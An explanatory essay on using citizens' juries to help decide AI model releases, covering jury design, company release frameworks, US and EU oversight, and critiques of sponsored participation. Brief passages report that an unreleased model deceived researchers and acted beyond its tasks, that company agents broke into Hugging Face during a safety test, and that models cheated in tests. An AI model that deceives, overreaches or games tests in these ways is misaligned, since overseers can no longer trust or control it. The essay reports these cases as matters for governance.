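# Citizens' juries and AI release decisions: representativeness, capture by sponsors, and the record so far

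## What a citizens' jury is, and who decides AI releases now

A citizens' jury is a small panel of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence on a public question for several days, discuss it and give a verdict. Public bodies have used such panels since the 1970s, mostly on planning, health and the environment. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, and executives then decide whether to release it. Some people now propose that a jury should help make that decision, or help set the level of ability that should stop a release.

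### Two inventors

Peter Dienel in Germany and Ned Crosby in the United States came up with the design separately. According to *Eulogy for a Deliberative Democracy Pioneer*, Dienel thought of the "planning cell" (*Planungszelle*) in 1969 or 1970 and ran the first one in 1971. Crosby, a political scientist, had his idea in 1971 while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics. He ran the first citizens' jury in 1974 and founded the Jefferson Center that year to refine the method. According to the obituary *Ned Crosby, 1936-2022*, he learned of Dienel's work ten years later and was delighted by it. The Jefferson Center's *Our History* says Crosby wanted to "enhance reason and empathy" among citizens discussing a policy or evaluating candidates for office.

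The designs differ mainly in scale. A planning cell has about 25 members, and Dienel ran several cells on the same question. By 2005 German organisers had run more than 350 cells, with as many as 24 on a single project. If several groups that never met reach the same conclusion, it probably does not depend on one persuasive member or an unusual draw of the lottery. Crosby's juries were usually single panels, which do not allow this check.

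Other countries adopted the American name, "citizens' jury". Participedia, an online database of public participation, lists more than 200 citizens' juries, over a tenth of all its cases. A citizens' assembly is a larger and longer version, usually with 40 to 150 members, sometimes more, who meet over several weekends. Researchers call all such bodies "mini-publics".

### One jury from start to finish

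Suppose a state environment agency has to decide whether to license a waste incinerator and wants a jury's advice. The agency is the sponsor, which means it commissions and pays for the jury. It will probably hire an organiser, a firm or charity that recruits, briefs and facilitates the jury.

Most of the work happens before any juror arrives. The South Australian Department of the Premier and Cabinet's checklist for running a jury begins with "Secure a sponsor", followed by recruiting a project team and setting up an advisory committee. The US Environmental Protection Agency warns in its guidance that an effective jury takes months to plan and that the costs can be high, because someone has to prepare the information and engage the experts and facilitators.

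Then someone writes the question, which organisers call the charge. Jurors asked "Should the agency license the incinerator?" can say no, but jurors asked "Under what conditions should the agency license the incinerator?" can do so only by rejecting the question as worded. In the South Australian checklist, the team sets the charge after selecting and notifying the jurors, though an agency that wants informative invitation letters has to settle at least the topic earlier.

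To recruit a citizens' jury, an organiser might send letters to 10,000 households picked at random. Most people will ignore them. If 400 reply that they are willing, the organiser draws perhaps 20 of those by stratified selection, a lottery constrained so that the panel matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Citizen Network's *DIY Democracy*, a guide to running a jury cheaply, describes the same sequence, with jurors drawn from people who have already expressed an interest. Whether such a panel represents the whole public, including people who ignored the letter, is a separate and partly mathematical question. The Jefferson Center's *Components of a Citizens Jury* recommends 15 to 24 jurors, though the Center has managed with 12.

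Jurors get an information pack beforehand and spend the first days hearing witnesses, whom the Jefferson Center divides into background experts and advocates. In a jury on an incinerator licence, for example, background experts explain how incinerators work, what they emit and what the law requires. Advocates argue for a position. The operator's engineer might support the licence, and a residents' group might oppose it. Jurors question both kinds of witness, and the Center coaches them in spotting bias and asking awkward questions. They need this coaching because a background expert may also have a position and not disclose it.

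An oversight panel of outsiders with differing views can check the question, the pack and the witness list for fairness before the hearings start. Here it would include both the operator and the residents. South Australia's advisory committee and the "stewarding committee" in the Citizen Network guide are roughly this kind of panel, although the guide recommends including ordinary people alongside "VIPs".

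After hearing the evidence, the jurors spend the remaining days deliberating. Facilitators run the discussion, often splitting the jury into small groups so that quiet members speak. They have no vote, but they decide when a point has had enough time and often write the flipchart summary that everyone then works from. The jurors can recommend a course of action or develop their own solutions, according to the Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries in Our Government*. On the last day they settle their recommendations, by vote if they cannot agree, and a report goes to the agency. A careful report includes the vote count and the minority's reasons.

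Unless a law or a prior promise binds it, the agency keeps its legal power over the licence and may do the opposite of what the jurors advised. The EPA places juries at the "empower" level of public participation because the sponsor is expected to implement the jury's decision, but that expectation does not by itself oblige the agency to do so.

Five choices in this sequence shape either the verdict or its effect, and a sponsor may control any of them, directly or through the organiser it pays:

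1. The question: what the jurors have to answer, and which answers the wording rules out.
2. The selection: who gets a letter, which traits the lottery balances, and who runs the draw.
3. The briefing and witnesses: what the jurors read, whom they hear, and for how long.
4. The facilitation: who chairs the discussion, divides up the time and drafts the summaries.
5. The response: whether the sponsor promises an answer in advance, publishes the report, and acts on it.

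These choices are independent. A sponsor can have a university run the lottery and still write the question itself, and a perfectly drawn jury may still hear only one side. An oversight panel mostly protects the fairness of the question and the briefing. It has little influence over the response to the jury's recommendations, and the sponsor has often appointed its members.

### What a jury is not

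Citizens' juries differ from trial juries, despite the similar name. The law summons jurors in a criminal trial to decide a question of fact about one defendant, and their verdict is binding. A judge with no stake in the outcome controls the procedure, and lawyers for each side choose the witnesses. Citizens' jurors are volunteers who usually answer a question about what ought to be done. The interested party may have paid for the procedure they follow, and nobody is obliged to act on their answer.

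Opinion polls reach far more people than citizens' juries but require far less of each participant. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September 2026, which The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. These figures describe the public mood better than any panel of 20 could. A jury is for questions that such polls don't answer, such as what the same people would conclude about a particular model after three days with its test results.

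A focus group is about as small as a jury, but its client wants to learn how people react. The participants talk for an hour or two, hear no opposing witnesses and recommend nothing. A stakeholder board may meet for years and have real influence. Its members are appointed to represent a group, such as a union, an industry or patients, or for their knowledge of a field, such as a branch of science. They can therefore be more expert and better connected than jurors, but the appointing body can also leave out its critics.

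### How a developer decides to release a model

Releasing an AI model involves several decisions. The developer chooses whether to make the model available, to whom (its own staff, selected customers, everyone), and with what safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. The developer may also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which is hard to undo because anyone who has downloaded them can keep a copy.

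Before deciding whether to release a model, the developer's staff test it. Some tests measure skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. In others, testers pose as malicious users and try to get past the safeguards, or watch how the model behaves when it has a task and some freedom to act. Outside testers often get access too. The company then compares the results with its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards or a halt. Each large developer writes these thresholds into its own safety framework.

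OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version published in April 2025, focuses on three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in the first area, for example, if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up wholly new routes to such harm, and it then requires safeguards even during development.

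OpenAI's sign-off process involves three parties, all inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appoints, reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework also lets OpenAI relax a requirement if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk.

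Someone has to decide where to set a threshold, which means deciding how much danger is acceptable in return for a useful product. Later, someone has to decide whether a given model has crossed it, and test scores alone seldom settle that. For example, a model may answer virology questions better than most virologists and still be of little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. Interpreting such results takes technical knowledge. Setting the acceptable level of danger looks more like the incinerator question, though the people deciding it still need someone to explain what the danger is.

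In September 2026 OpenAI used its discretion to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend, Reuters reported.

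OpenAI ran the tests, set the bar and made the decision. Its willingness to give up a flagship product at short notice is evidence that internal review can change what a company does. It is weaker evidence that the bar was in the right place, since outsiders learned of the decision only after OpenAI had made it. Earlier in 2026, in a case that reflects less well on the company, a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a safety test. The New York Times reported that staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before and been ignored, and that executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Duball relays that account in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

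### Who else has power over a release

The European Commission has the strongest outside power over AI releases. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the largest general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so the company still makes the initial decision. A scientific panel of independent experts and a forum of industry, academic and civil-society members advise the Commission, but neither is chosen by lottery.

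California regulates more lightly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives their thresholds some legal force in the state, but the developers still choose the thresholds.

Federal arrangements for AI releases in the United States are mostly voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to frontier models, the most capable ones, before wider release. The order stopped well short of making this mandatory, The Next Web noted in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies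 promised "robust internal controls" on their models, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Duball found no announced means of enforcing it.

The companies later agreed to deadlines at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. They are to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to hold a first board-committee review by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

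The auditors' brief is also narrow. The Straits Times reported that they are to assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended, so an auditor could find every control working at a company whose thresholds are far too lax. Trump has also suggested a board of about ten people to oversee the industry, without naming any members. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he doubted it was wise to trust self-policing so much and wanted assurance that the companies' intentions matched the public's interest. The administration has some ties to the companies it would be overseeing. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president.

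OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The founders hope to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and the new body's enforcement powers remain undefined.

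*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail on the plan. The body would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not agreed whether it should test models itself, which the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does in part. The people under discussion for its leadership included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be included in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the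 body would become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards.

Washington's informal influence may be larger than these documents suggest. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Neither the June order nor the accord contains such a requirement, so any approval that officials now give or withhold must rest on private dealings with the companies.

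Schiff's is one of three such proposals before Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft and the only one with backing from both parties, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, whereas GPT-6 Astra and its abandoned successor were due out about a month apart.

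## The case for giving juries a say on AI releases

Most people who want juries involved in AI releases accept that experts should run the tests, but object to who makes the judgement that follows. A capability threshold combines an estimate of how dangerous a model is with a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and for whom. Supporters of juries argue that expertise settles only the estimate. The Collective Intelligence Project, which experiments with ways of gathering public input on AI, complains in *Alignment Assemblies* that, by default, a small percentage of the people with a stake decide how and when to release models and what counts as appropriate risk.

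### Two evaluators who agree on the numbers

Suppose two evaluators test the same model. Both conclude that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 1,000 people, an average of one death a year. They also agree that the model will save five lives a year by helping doctors spot diseases earlier. The first evaluator would release it because five is more than one, but the second would hold it back.

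More testing won't settle this, since the evaluators already agree on every number the tests could produce and disagree only about how to weigh them. The second evaluator thinks 1,000 deaths in one incident are worse than 1,000 deaths scattered over many years, because a disaster on that scale also overwhelms hospitals and wrecks whole communities. If they are *w* times worse, the expected harm is *w* × 1 and the benefit is 5, so releasing the model makes sense only if *w* is below 5. The first evaluator has in effect set *w* at 1, and the second might set it at 10.

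They may also disagree about who should bear the risk. The five people saved each year are probably patients at hospitals that pay for the model, while the thousand who might die may never have used it. An evaluator who thinks it wrong to impose danger on bystanders could refuse the release even with *w* at 1. If ten developers release equally risky models, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such incident rises to about 1% a year. A company can't tell from the test results whether it should worry about that total or only about its own share.

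A developer that sets a threshold answers all these questions, even if it never discusses them. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk of severe harm, and somebody has to decide what is sufficient. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave a rough answer in public when he explained how OpenAI's approach to guardrails differs from Anthropic's. He said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

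Austin adds that the vast majority of people would reject the trade, which goes a little beyond the evidence. In the poll Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. These people clearly want more caution than they are getting, but we can't work out a value of *w* from their answers. Jurors who had spent a day questioning the two evaluators could at least say which one they agreed with and why.

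In practice, unlike in the example, evaluators seldom agree on the estimate. One might say 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. Part of that gap comes from how they read the evidence, but part may come from how much evidence each wants before calling a model dangerous. The amount of evidence they want depends on whether they are more worried about blocking a useful product or about missing a danger that kills people. Value judgements therefore affect the testing as well. This strengthens the case for involving outsiders, but it also means that a jury cannot simply take the facts from experts and add the values afterwards.

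### Why a lottery

Elected politicians already judge acceptable risk for roads, medicines and power stations, but advocates of juries think they have the wrong incentives to judge it for AI releases. On the Denizen podcast, Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the democracy organisation DemocracyNext (DemNext), argued that random selection removes the short horizon of the electoral cycle, the need for campaign money and the lobbying that comes with it. Assembly members cannot stand for re-election, so they don't have to worry about keeping their seats.

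The argument that jurors are harder to influence than politicians is fairly strong for AI, given how much OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife donated to the committee aligned with President Trump. Jurors have no campaigns to fund. A company doesn't know whom to court until the jurors are drawn, and a few days later they return to jobs that seldom depend on the AI industry. Professional evaluators are easier to influence because the labs they examine may be their next clients or employers.

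How long the jurors serve matters, though. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave, from a pool drawn from AI labs and other bodies. Three months of teaching would probably make them better judges than three days would. But two years gives lobbyists plenty of time to get to know them, and experts from government and industry would compile the teaching materials. Whatever the length of service, a lottery protects only the choice of members, so a sponsor that controls the question or the witness list can still influence the jury without winning over individual jurors.

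### A witness for a stag hunt

The idea of choosing citizens by lot to govern AI is a few years old. In May 2023 Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress that the United States needed an AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration, and Marcus suggested that scientific experts test new systems before their public release. A month later Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, argued for adding randomly selected citizens. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

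The two returned to the subject in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for AI models to improve more slowly. He also promised independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems, much like an employee's, and Altman made the same promise within hours. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The statement said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

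In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) describe this pressure as two nested races: American labs race each other, and the United States races China. Labs and officials also use the fear of losing to China as their main argument against binding rules at home, so ending the international race would remove the best excuse for the domestic one.

Landemore and Tang think an AI race between labs or countries is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what many people assume it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, which is named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would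 rather have a share of the stag, so he leaves only when he stops trusting the others to stay. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one lab or country gets by racing on.

Some invented payoffs show why the distinction matters. The numbers are what one lab gets out of each combination:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
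| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the lab's confidence that its rival will slow down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Anything that raises the lab's confidence past that point means it should slow down, even though the payoffs are the same and nobody has threatened it. That confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If five others must all hold back and each is 90% reliable, the chance that all of them do is only 59%.

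If the 3 becomes a 5, racing alone beats a shared slowdown and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then the better choice at every value of *p*, and reassurance is useless. So the proposal depends on whether the players believe a lone lead is worth less than a shared slowdown. Landemore and Tang say it is, because the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump apparently disagrees. Hendrix reports that when Trump rejected a slowdown in September, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

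If it is a stag hunt, the players need assurance, which Landemore and Tang divide into verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could supply the verification. But the labs engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' reports will not reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. Tang had already argued in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that voluntary pledges needed international cooperation behind them. Tang also noted there that OpenAI's models had cheated in tests before the Hugging Face break-in, and that this came to light only after an outside company was harmed.

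Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different doubt about the evaluators. Amodei had compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Whether monitoring needs penalties depends on the same disputed payoffs. In a stag hunt, a trusted report that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace could be enough, but in a prisoner's dilemma only penalties would work, and an assembly cannot impose any.

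The witness Landemore and Tang propose is a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. Its members could hardly inspect a model themselves, so they would presumably question the evaluators and judge their findings against limits that the labs had not written. Independence from governments looks like the hardest condition to meet. Recruiting a random sample of people in China without the Chinese government's permission would be very difficult, and if that government was involved in the selection, the US government would have a reason to distrust the result.

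A body that watched the pace of AI would not have to slow everything. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records Tang comparing AI tools with means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that language translation is safe and should speed up, and that computing power meant for systems nobody yet understands should go to areas known to be safe. Somebody would still have to decide which tools are safe, which is again a threshold decision.

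### Starting on the companies' own platforms

A month before the stag hunt essay, Landemore published a plan that gives the companies a much larger role. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), she says that if there were a few years to spare, the right course would be in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. She fears there is less time, so she would begin with the AI companies' products, which can hold two-way conversations with more people at once than any government or broadcaster can. OpenAI alone reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026.

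Her plan has three tiers. In the first, chatbots would ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. In the second, people would deliberate online with help from AI facilitators, and would test and sometimes replace the models' draft. The third and slowest tier would be local and national citizens' assemblies, with referenda where possible, followed by a final global assembly that could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier texts.

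Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. The people who answered might not be representative, and she replies only that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. Models that summarise the world's opinions could skew the summary in the same way. And if a single model wrote the draft, all the reasoning would come from a system built by one lab, which has an interest in the outcome. Having several models debate would leave more of a record, but a few labs would still control them.

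This plan is hard to reconcile with the September essay's claim that evaluators lack credibility when the labs hire them. A consultation that runs on the labs' products, and uses a lab's model to ask the questions and draft the answer, has the same defect. It would also reach few people in China, where OpenAI and Google do not offer their chatbots, so the Chinese government would have little reason to accept the result.

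This problem has two partial solutions. First, the August plan is about what AI is for and the September one is about how fast it should advance, and a company might be a tolerable host for the broad question but an unacceptable one for the narrow question about its own releases. Second, Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and guarantee that a process started by companies "does not end as one owned by them". But that safeguard would come late, because whoever writes the first draft strongly influences what later bodies argue about, and if time is as short as she fears, the first draft may be the only one. The first tier could therefore produce a useful list of public concerns, but not the trusted witness of the September essay.

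The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners invoke against violators. She admits that many signatories violate it daily. This is a limitation for release decisions, because a company under pressure to launch next month may not care much about its reputation over decades.

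Other campaigners want to build deliberation into existing international bodies. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* calls for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Its supporters launched a white paper around meetings in Geneva in July 2026, then sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. The executive summary, reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, warns that without public engagement AI governance "will lack legitimacy and risk public backlash".

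Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had earlier set out several possible forms, including a network of local dialogues feeding into a global report, open digital platforms, and an expert group with money to put AI questions to existing assemblies. For example, a standing assembly on climate change could consider AI's effect on the environment. However, in a paper on "AI localism" written before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, DemNext and its partners favoured local and regional deliberation over a global assembly.

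### How much power to hand over

These proposals differ in who would sit on a panel and how much it could decide. In *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) offer a scale for the panel's power, from Level 0, where a company or regulator decides everything alone, to Level 5, where democratic bodies also control the process itself. They illustrate it with rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. The right-hand column below applies the scale to an invented release.

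| Level | What the democratic process does | Example: a jury wants to delay a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | No jury meets |
| 1 | Informs the authority, which chooses when to ask and what to ask | Executives read the advice and do as they like |
| 2 | Makes a complete decision, which stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it under criteria set beforehand | The delay takes effect unless the board can cite one of its published grounds for a veto |
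| 3 | Makes a binding decision, within its remit and where feasible | The delay takes effect |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a condition agreed in advance occurs | Any model that reaches "High" goes to a jury automatically |
| 5 | Also governs when and how such processes happen, through checks and balances | One randomly selected body picks the models for review and another can change the rules |

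The step from Level 3 to Level 4 probably matters most for releases. At Level 3 the jury's decision binds the company, but the company still chooses whether to call a jury, so it can avoid an unwelcome verdict by never calling one. At Level 4 it gives up that choice. Ovadya and colleagues suggest the deployment of a newly trained model as one possible trigger for updating rules on persuasion.

They also say that an organisation need not treat every decision alike. As an illustration, which they do not argue for, decisions about releasing a model might sit at Level 2 while decisions about the model specification, the document that guides its training and behaviour, sit at Level 4. This makes some sense, because behaviour rules can wait for a yearly panel, whereas a company may learn something alarming or commercially urgent just before a launch. But a company with a Level 2 veto could overrule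 a jury's "no", which would make the jury pointless in exactly the case where it mattered. A sensible version of Level 2 might let the company overrule only a "yes", since doing so is just being more careful than the public asked.

Ovadya and colleagues don't assume that a higher level is better. Before an authority hands over more power, they want good deliberation, an authority that can bind itself, and a public that knows about the process and trusts it. A weak panel with a lot of power would invite a backlash. They leave open when a higher level is worth its drawbacks and risks. They also leave open whether the relevant public is local, national or global, which is a major question for an AI release. Several of them work for organisations that run or supply tools for public deliberations, and two worked for Meta.

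### Which tasks suit a panel

A panel's power should also depend on its task. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides AI governance into four tasks and would give assemblies a full role in only two.

Xiyue argues that assemblies are best at articulating values, including how much risk a society will bear and for what purpose. This work is slow, but it isn't urgent. Xiyue's model is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while debating who should carry the burden. Diagnosing a technical incident, by contrast, requires specialists who can work quickly, and sharing the details with a large lay group could spread dangerous information.

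In an emergency, officials have to act before any assembly could meet. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can act quickly within bounds the public has considered. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether institutions acted legitimately by comparing their actions with the norms set at the start.

A release decision involves more than one of these. Reading a model's test results resembles diagnosis, while deciding whether the danger is worth it is a matter of values. By Xiyue's reasoning, a panel should state the acceptable risk before the model exists, let specialists measure the model's actual risk, and later check that the company kept to the limit. Critics doubt that lay people have the ability or the authority to do even this.

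### Four possible mandates

The proposals so far describe four different jobs for a jury. The most modest is to advise on a single release. A company or regulator would call a jury after the main tests and before the launch, and could ignore its advice, which puts this job at Level 1. The jurors would judge a real model and could question the people who had tested it. But developers can launch models faster than anyone can plan a jury, so the sponsor would need jurors and briefing material ready before it knew which model they would be judging.

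Setting thresholds in advance avoids that rush and fits Xiyue's first task. A jury might decide, for instance, that no company should release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an incident killing 1,000 people. The model in the earlier example would fail because its risk, 1 in 1,000, is ten times that limit, and its two evaluators would no longer need to agree about *w*. Developers usually define thresholds by what a model can do, and seldom by probabilities, so specialists would have to translate the jury's limit into tests. A later jury would have to revisit the limit as models and defences changed.

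A veto would be far stronger. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested replacing OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world, or adding such an assembly to the board, according to Democracy Without Borders. OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, so an assembly with the board's powers could too. The assembly would have to be a standing body or meet automatically when a model crossed a threshold, because otherwise the company could avoid a veto by not convening it.

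The remaining mandate is review after the event. A jury could examine whether a developer had followed its own framework, or why managers had ignored staff who warned them before a test went wrong. It would face no launch deadline, and by then the company might be able to disclose more. The review would come too late to recall a model whose weights were already public, but the jury could still recommend a stricter threshold for the next model.

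## Nelkin's case that sponsored participation serves the sponsor

Each of these mandates needs a sponsor, and the likeliest sponsors are AI developers and governments that want the industry to grow. Dorothy Nelkin, an American sociologist at Cornell University, studied a similar arrangement in the 1970s, when several European governments responded to fierce opposition to their nuclear power programs with information campaigns, councils and discussion groups. She found that some of these governments mainly wanted to persuade people to accept decisions that had already been made.

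Nelkin wrote about these experiments in a book, *Technological Decisions and Democracy* (1977), and in papers with Michael Pollak, an OECD official, including *Nuclear protest and national policy* (1981). Her argument is easiest to follow in a 1979 review essay, "Scientific Knowledge, Public Policy, and Democracy".

### Knowledge as a political resource

Nelkin regards scientific knowledge as a resource, like land, labour or capital, and thinks that whoever controls its production has political power. If a ministry says that technical constraints leave only one option, people without some technical competence of their own can object, but they can't tell whether the claim is true or propose a realistic alternative.

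Nelkin was writing when governments increasingly relied on experts. In 1975, 45 US federal agencies had 1,267 advisory committees with more than 22,000 members. Some scholars thought scientists had become a new ruling elite. Others saw them as servants of politicians and business, who called in experts to make decisions they had already made look legitimate and objective. Nelkin thought this dispute was hard to resolve, but noted that both sides agreed that controlling knowledge was important. Her criticism of sponsored participation resembles the second view, with citizens in the role of the experts.

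In the essay, Nelkin also argues against leaving the facts to a neutral tribunal. In 1932 the physicist Robert Millikan proposed a jury of scientists to establish the "true social facts" about the Depression, which experts would then use to set policy. About forty years later Arthur Kantrowitz promoted a "science court", in which scientist-judges would hear rival experts and rule on the technical side of a controversy. Nelkin objects that both proposals assume people can establish facts independently of values and assess knowledge without considering its uses. Her objection also applies to a plan in which specialists measure an AI model's risk and jurors only set the limit.

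Publishing more information does not solve the problem either. By the late 1970s American citizens had a legal right to many government documents, but the Federal Register, where agencies announce their rules, ran to 60,000 three-column pages a year. Agencies charged for searches and photocopies, and people often didn't know which document to ask for. Information produced by a technology's promoters might also be of no use to its critics. Nelkin concluded that the public needed its own sources of expertise. Similarly, a jury given 300 pages of test results by an AI developer would need an outsider to point out which tests the company had not run.

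### Three governments explain nuclear power

West Germany's government started a "citizens' dialogue" (*Bürgerdialog*) on nuclear power in 1974. It paid churches, trade unions and adult-education bodies to run discussion groups on the technology's merits and faults. Most of these hosts had no stake in reactors, but the nuclear industry had carefully prepared much of the material, which described the benefits of nuclear energy. The programme's stated purpose was to maintain or restore confidence in the democratic process, which a government could in principle do without changing its reactor plans.

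France created a council on nuclear information in 1977, with scientists, politicians and representatives of environmental groups as members. The council reviewed what the government published about nuclear energy and recommended what else it should release. It had no mandate to produce its own expert studies and could not force the government to disclose documents that officials considered confidential. The environmentalists on the council could therefore examine only what the government chose to show them. Nelkin judged that the main aim in both countries was to convince people that nuclear energy was necessary and safe.

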